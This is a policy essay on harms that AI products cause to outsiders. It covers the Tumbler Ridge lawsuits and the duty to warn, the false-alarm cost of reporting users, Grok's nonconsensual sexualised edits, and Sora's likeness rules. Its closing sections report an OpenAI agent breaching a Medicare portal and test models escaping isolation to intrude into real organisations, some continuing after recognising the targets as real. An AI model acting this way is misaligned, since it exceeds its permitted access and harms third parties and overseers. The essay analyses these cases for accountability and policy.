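OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argues, among other things, that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, so moving the cases could greatly reduce what OpenAI would pay if it lost.

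In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, except for tactical advice and some identifying details. Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that she found OpenAI had not shown that the need for secrecy outweighed the public interest. The motion to dismiss was still pending when a less redacted version became public on 7 December.

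OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Soon after the shooting, the company told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules for reporting users and would have reported this account under the new rules.

### The duty to warn

American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. A student named Prosenjit Poddar had told a psychologist at a university hospital that he planned to kill a young woman when she came back from abroad. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but soon let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her parents,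 and about two months later he killed her.

The court held that her parents could sue. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police. The duty arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient, and it can override confidentiality when the public is in danger.

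Four years later the court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a boy who had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood but hadn't said which one. Within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court found no duty to warn the police, local parents or the boy's mother, partly because he hadn't threatened anyone in particular and the court doubted that a general warning would do much good.

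OpenAI relies on both limits. It denies having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a readily identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It makes a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and adds that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

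The comparison with a therapist is imperfect, because OpenAI never examined Van Rootselaar and a company with hundreds of millions of users can't know them as a therapist knows a patient. But OpenAI had her words in writing and had judged them serious enough to close her account. If courts based a duty on that knowledge, however, a developer could avoid the duty by not monitoring its users. A law that required reports would therefore also need to require some monitoring.

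The lack of a named victim matters less when the warning would go to the police, because they can visit a suspect without knowing who might be attacked. Police in Tumbler Ridge had already been to the family's home over concerns about the shooter's mental health. A report might have persuaded them to return, or it might have told them little they didn't know. A court would have to decide whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

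The "failure to warn" claims in the Adams case are product liability claims that OpenAI should have told people about ChatGPT's dangers. A warning on the screen might have helped Soelberg or a relative who used his computer, but Adams would probably never have seen it.

### False alarms and privacy

Reporting users has a cost, and its size depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. A filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everybody else:

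False alarms: 500 million × 1/10,000 = 50,000

Real threats: 90

Only about one flagged user in 560 is dangerous. If the developer reported all of them, police would question thousands of novelists, gamers and people who were angry for an evening. Now suppose that trained reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 80% of the real threats:

False alarms: 50,000 × 1% = 500

Real threats: 90 × 80% = 72

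About one report in eight would then concern a real attacker. A large developer can afford to review 50,000 accounts a year, or about 137 a day. False alarms therefore justify paying for careful review much more than they justify never reporting anyone. Reporting would still harm the 500 innocent people. A police visit can be dangerous for someone who is mentally ill, and in some countries a company that reports its users may expose dissidents.

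Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Therapists raised the same worry about the Tarasoff decision, and a dissenting judge thought it would increase violence because patients would avoid treatment. Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to give warnings raised homicides by about 5%. This is only one study, and states differ in many other ways, but it is enough to show that a reporting rule could backfire.

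A would-be attacker can also move to a system that nobody monitors. According to OpenAI's motion, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer ChatGPT and would use other AI tools, and her use then fell by more than 90%. A developer should first make its model less likely to reinforce a delusion or help plan an attack, because this avoids the loss of privacy that comes with reporting users. It should report those who remain dangerous anyway, since closing their accounts doesn't make them less dangerous to other people.

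### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, xAI made it easy for people on X, its social network, to use the Grok chatbot to edit photographs that others had posted. Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok often posted the results publicly under the women's own posts. Some of the pictures showed children. Users targeted particular people, who might learn of it only when the images appeared.

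Two counts give an idea of the scale. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children:

11 days ÷ 23,000 images ≈ one image of a child every 41 seconds

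The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be a fifth higher or lower from sampling error alone. The campaign group also counted swimwear and didn't examine the users' requests. Its total of 3 million therefore includes some invented people and perhaps some adults who had asked for pictures of themselves, but even a small fraction of that total would be many victims.

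xAI had good reason to expect this. Apps that undress women in photographs had existed for years. In August 2025, a journalist at The Verge found that Grok's "spicy" video setting produced topless footage of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity, and consumer groups asked regulators to investigate. xAI's own rules banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. But its risk framework, published that same month, concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the company seems not to have published any assessment of the editing feature's effect on the people in the photographs.

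Grok lacked some simple safeguards. It didn't check whether the person in a photograph had agreed to the edit, gave people who posted photographs no reliable way to exclude them from editing, and didn't effectively block edits that put real people into revealing clothes. X first limited image generation on the site to paying customers, which didn't protect women from those customers, and then announced a block on such edits on 14 January. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later that month with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still complied with most of their requests, even when they said the person hadn't consented.

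Governments acted within weeks:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.
- Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January.
- California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later.
- The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January.

The Commission's case is the most relevant to release decisions. European law requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks before they add a feature that could greatly change those risks, and the Commission is examining whether X did so for Grok. If X released Grok without that assessment, it could have broken the law before anyone used the feature to edit a photograph.

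American law offered victims less. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but websites didn't have to remove them on request until May 2026. Many of the bikini pictures probably fell outside the law's definition of an intimate image. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued the company over altered images of herself. xAI sued her in return, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas. Accepting those terms to use a social network did not mean she had agreed to let its chatbot undress her in images.

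### Sora's likeness rules

OpenAI had shown three months earlier that an app could require people's consent before using their likeness. The rules of its Sora video app, launched in September 2025, required a user to record herself before others could put her in a video. She chose who could use her likeness, could withdraw permission later, and could see every video that included her, even unpublished drafts. At launch, OpenAI also blocked users from uploading photographs of realistic-looking people, and its safety document treated sexual content that used someone's likeness as a separate test category.

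OpenAI's rules for Sora had gaps. They let users depict dead public figures, and some users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until his estate objected. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos without his agreement, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after he complained. Still, the default rule worked in favour of people who had never heard of Sora, whereas people depicted by Grok had to discover the pictures and then try to get them removed.

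Requiring consent from the person whose likeness a user wants wouldn't make ordinary life unworkable, as requiring it from everyone a driver puts at risk would. That person is usually identifiable, and if she doesn't answer, the user only has to go without one picture.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages:

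| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
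| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a weakness |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September. At that stage he believed the agent had accessed no personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI's review also found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The direct harm seems to have been small, but the agency did not know for 84 days that its system had been breached, and OpenAI knew for at least the last 30 of those days.

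Albanese objected to the delay and the choice of a general mailbox (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force (AAP, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The prime minister's department examined incident reporting and possible criminal offences in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider making developers report AI safety incidents by a fixed deadline (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). It is also weighing a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents.

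### Test agents that reached real organisations

On 21 July, after the Medicare breach but before its discovery, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

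The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. Each test was a hacking exercise with a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other.

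In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after identifying the system as real. In another, harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company. Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet but dismissed the possibility. The third model, a research prototype, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

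The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. In September the company disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Kok Tin Gan, who co-founded a cybersecurity firm, expects more cases (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

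Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a developer that ran a million tests under the same conditions would expect about 43 to reach a real organisation. The rate depends heavily on the faulty set-up. It could fall close to zero if the tests were properly isolated, or rise if the models become more capable and the isolation doesn't improve.

Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. It had left them off because the tests were meant to measure what the model could do without them. A model tested without safeguards can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders during testing than after release. Anthropic has promised closer monitoring of test runs and stricter checks on outside testing companies, and is discussing an independent review with METR.

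A release assessment may come too late to prevent this kind of harm. Anthropic doesn't plan to release the research prototype, so an assessor who waited for a release decision would never examine it. Before the first test that involves hacking or an internet connection, somebody needs to protect the organisations the prototype might reach by asking who could get hurt. The same question applies to internal use, because OpenAI's agent was doing ordinary research into health spending.

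### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was this kind of harm foreseeable? | Would a typical pre-release assessment have counted it? | Who bore the cost at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Partly. OpenAI knew about sycophancy three months before, but mainly as a danger to users | Probably not. The tests were mostly about users and catastrophic misuse | Adams and her family |
| Tumbler Ridge | Yes in general. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen this attack is in dispute | Only in part. Tests of violent requests measure refusals, not victims | The victims, their families and the town |
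| Grok | Yes. Similar apps existed and reporters had found the problem in August | Yes, if anyone had assessed the people in the photographs | The women and children in the pictures |
| Medicare portal | Yes in general, since the agent had internet access and few safeguards | No. The harm came from internal use | Services Australia and taxpayers |
| Test agents | Yes in general, since the tests asked models to hack | No. The harm came from the tests | The organisations they entered |

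Before releasing a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, a developer can be nearly certain that some of them will attack someone, though it can't know who the victims will be. It knows enough to estimate the harm and decide who will review threats and when they will call the police. Once its staff have read a user's plans, the developer may know enough to protect particular people, which is why the June 2025 decision is so important to the Tumbler Ridge suits.

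The size of the harm also affects whether anyone counts it. The toll at Tumbler Ridge, including the 27 injured, was below the catastrophic risk threshold in California's SB 53, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The Grok images may have harmed many thousands of people and killed none, so an assessment that counted only deaths would have put their harm at zero. xAI would have needed to count something else, such as the people whom users sexualise without consent.

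In all five cases, outsiders were harmed first, though the developers may later have to pay for some of the harm. A jury could award damages to the Adams and Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, and regulators could fine X. Anthropic is helping to repair the systems of two of the organisations its models entered. But the Tumbler Ridge families have already spent months in litigation, and OpenAI is still arguing that they sued in the wrong country.
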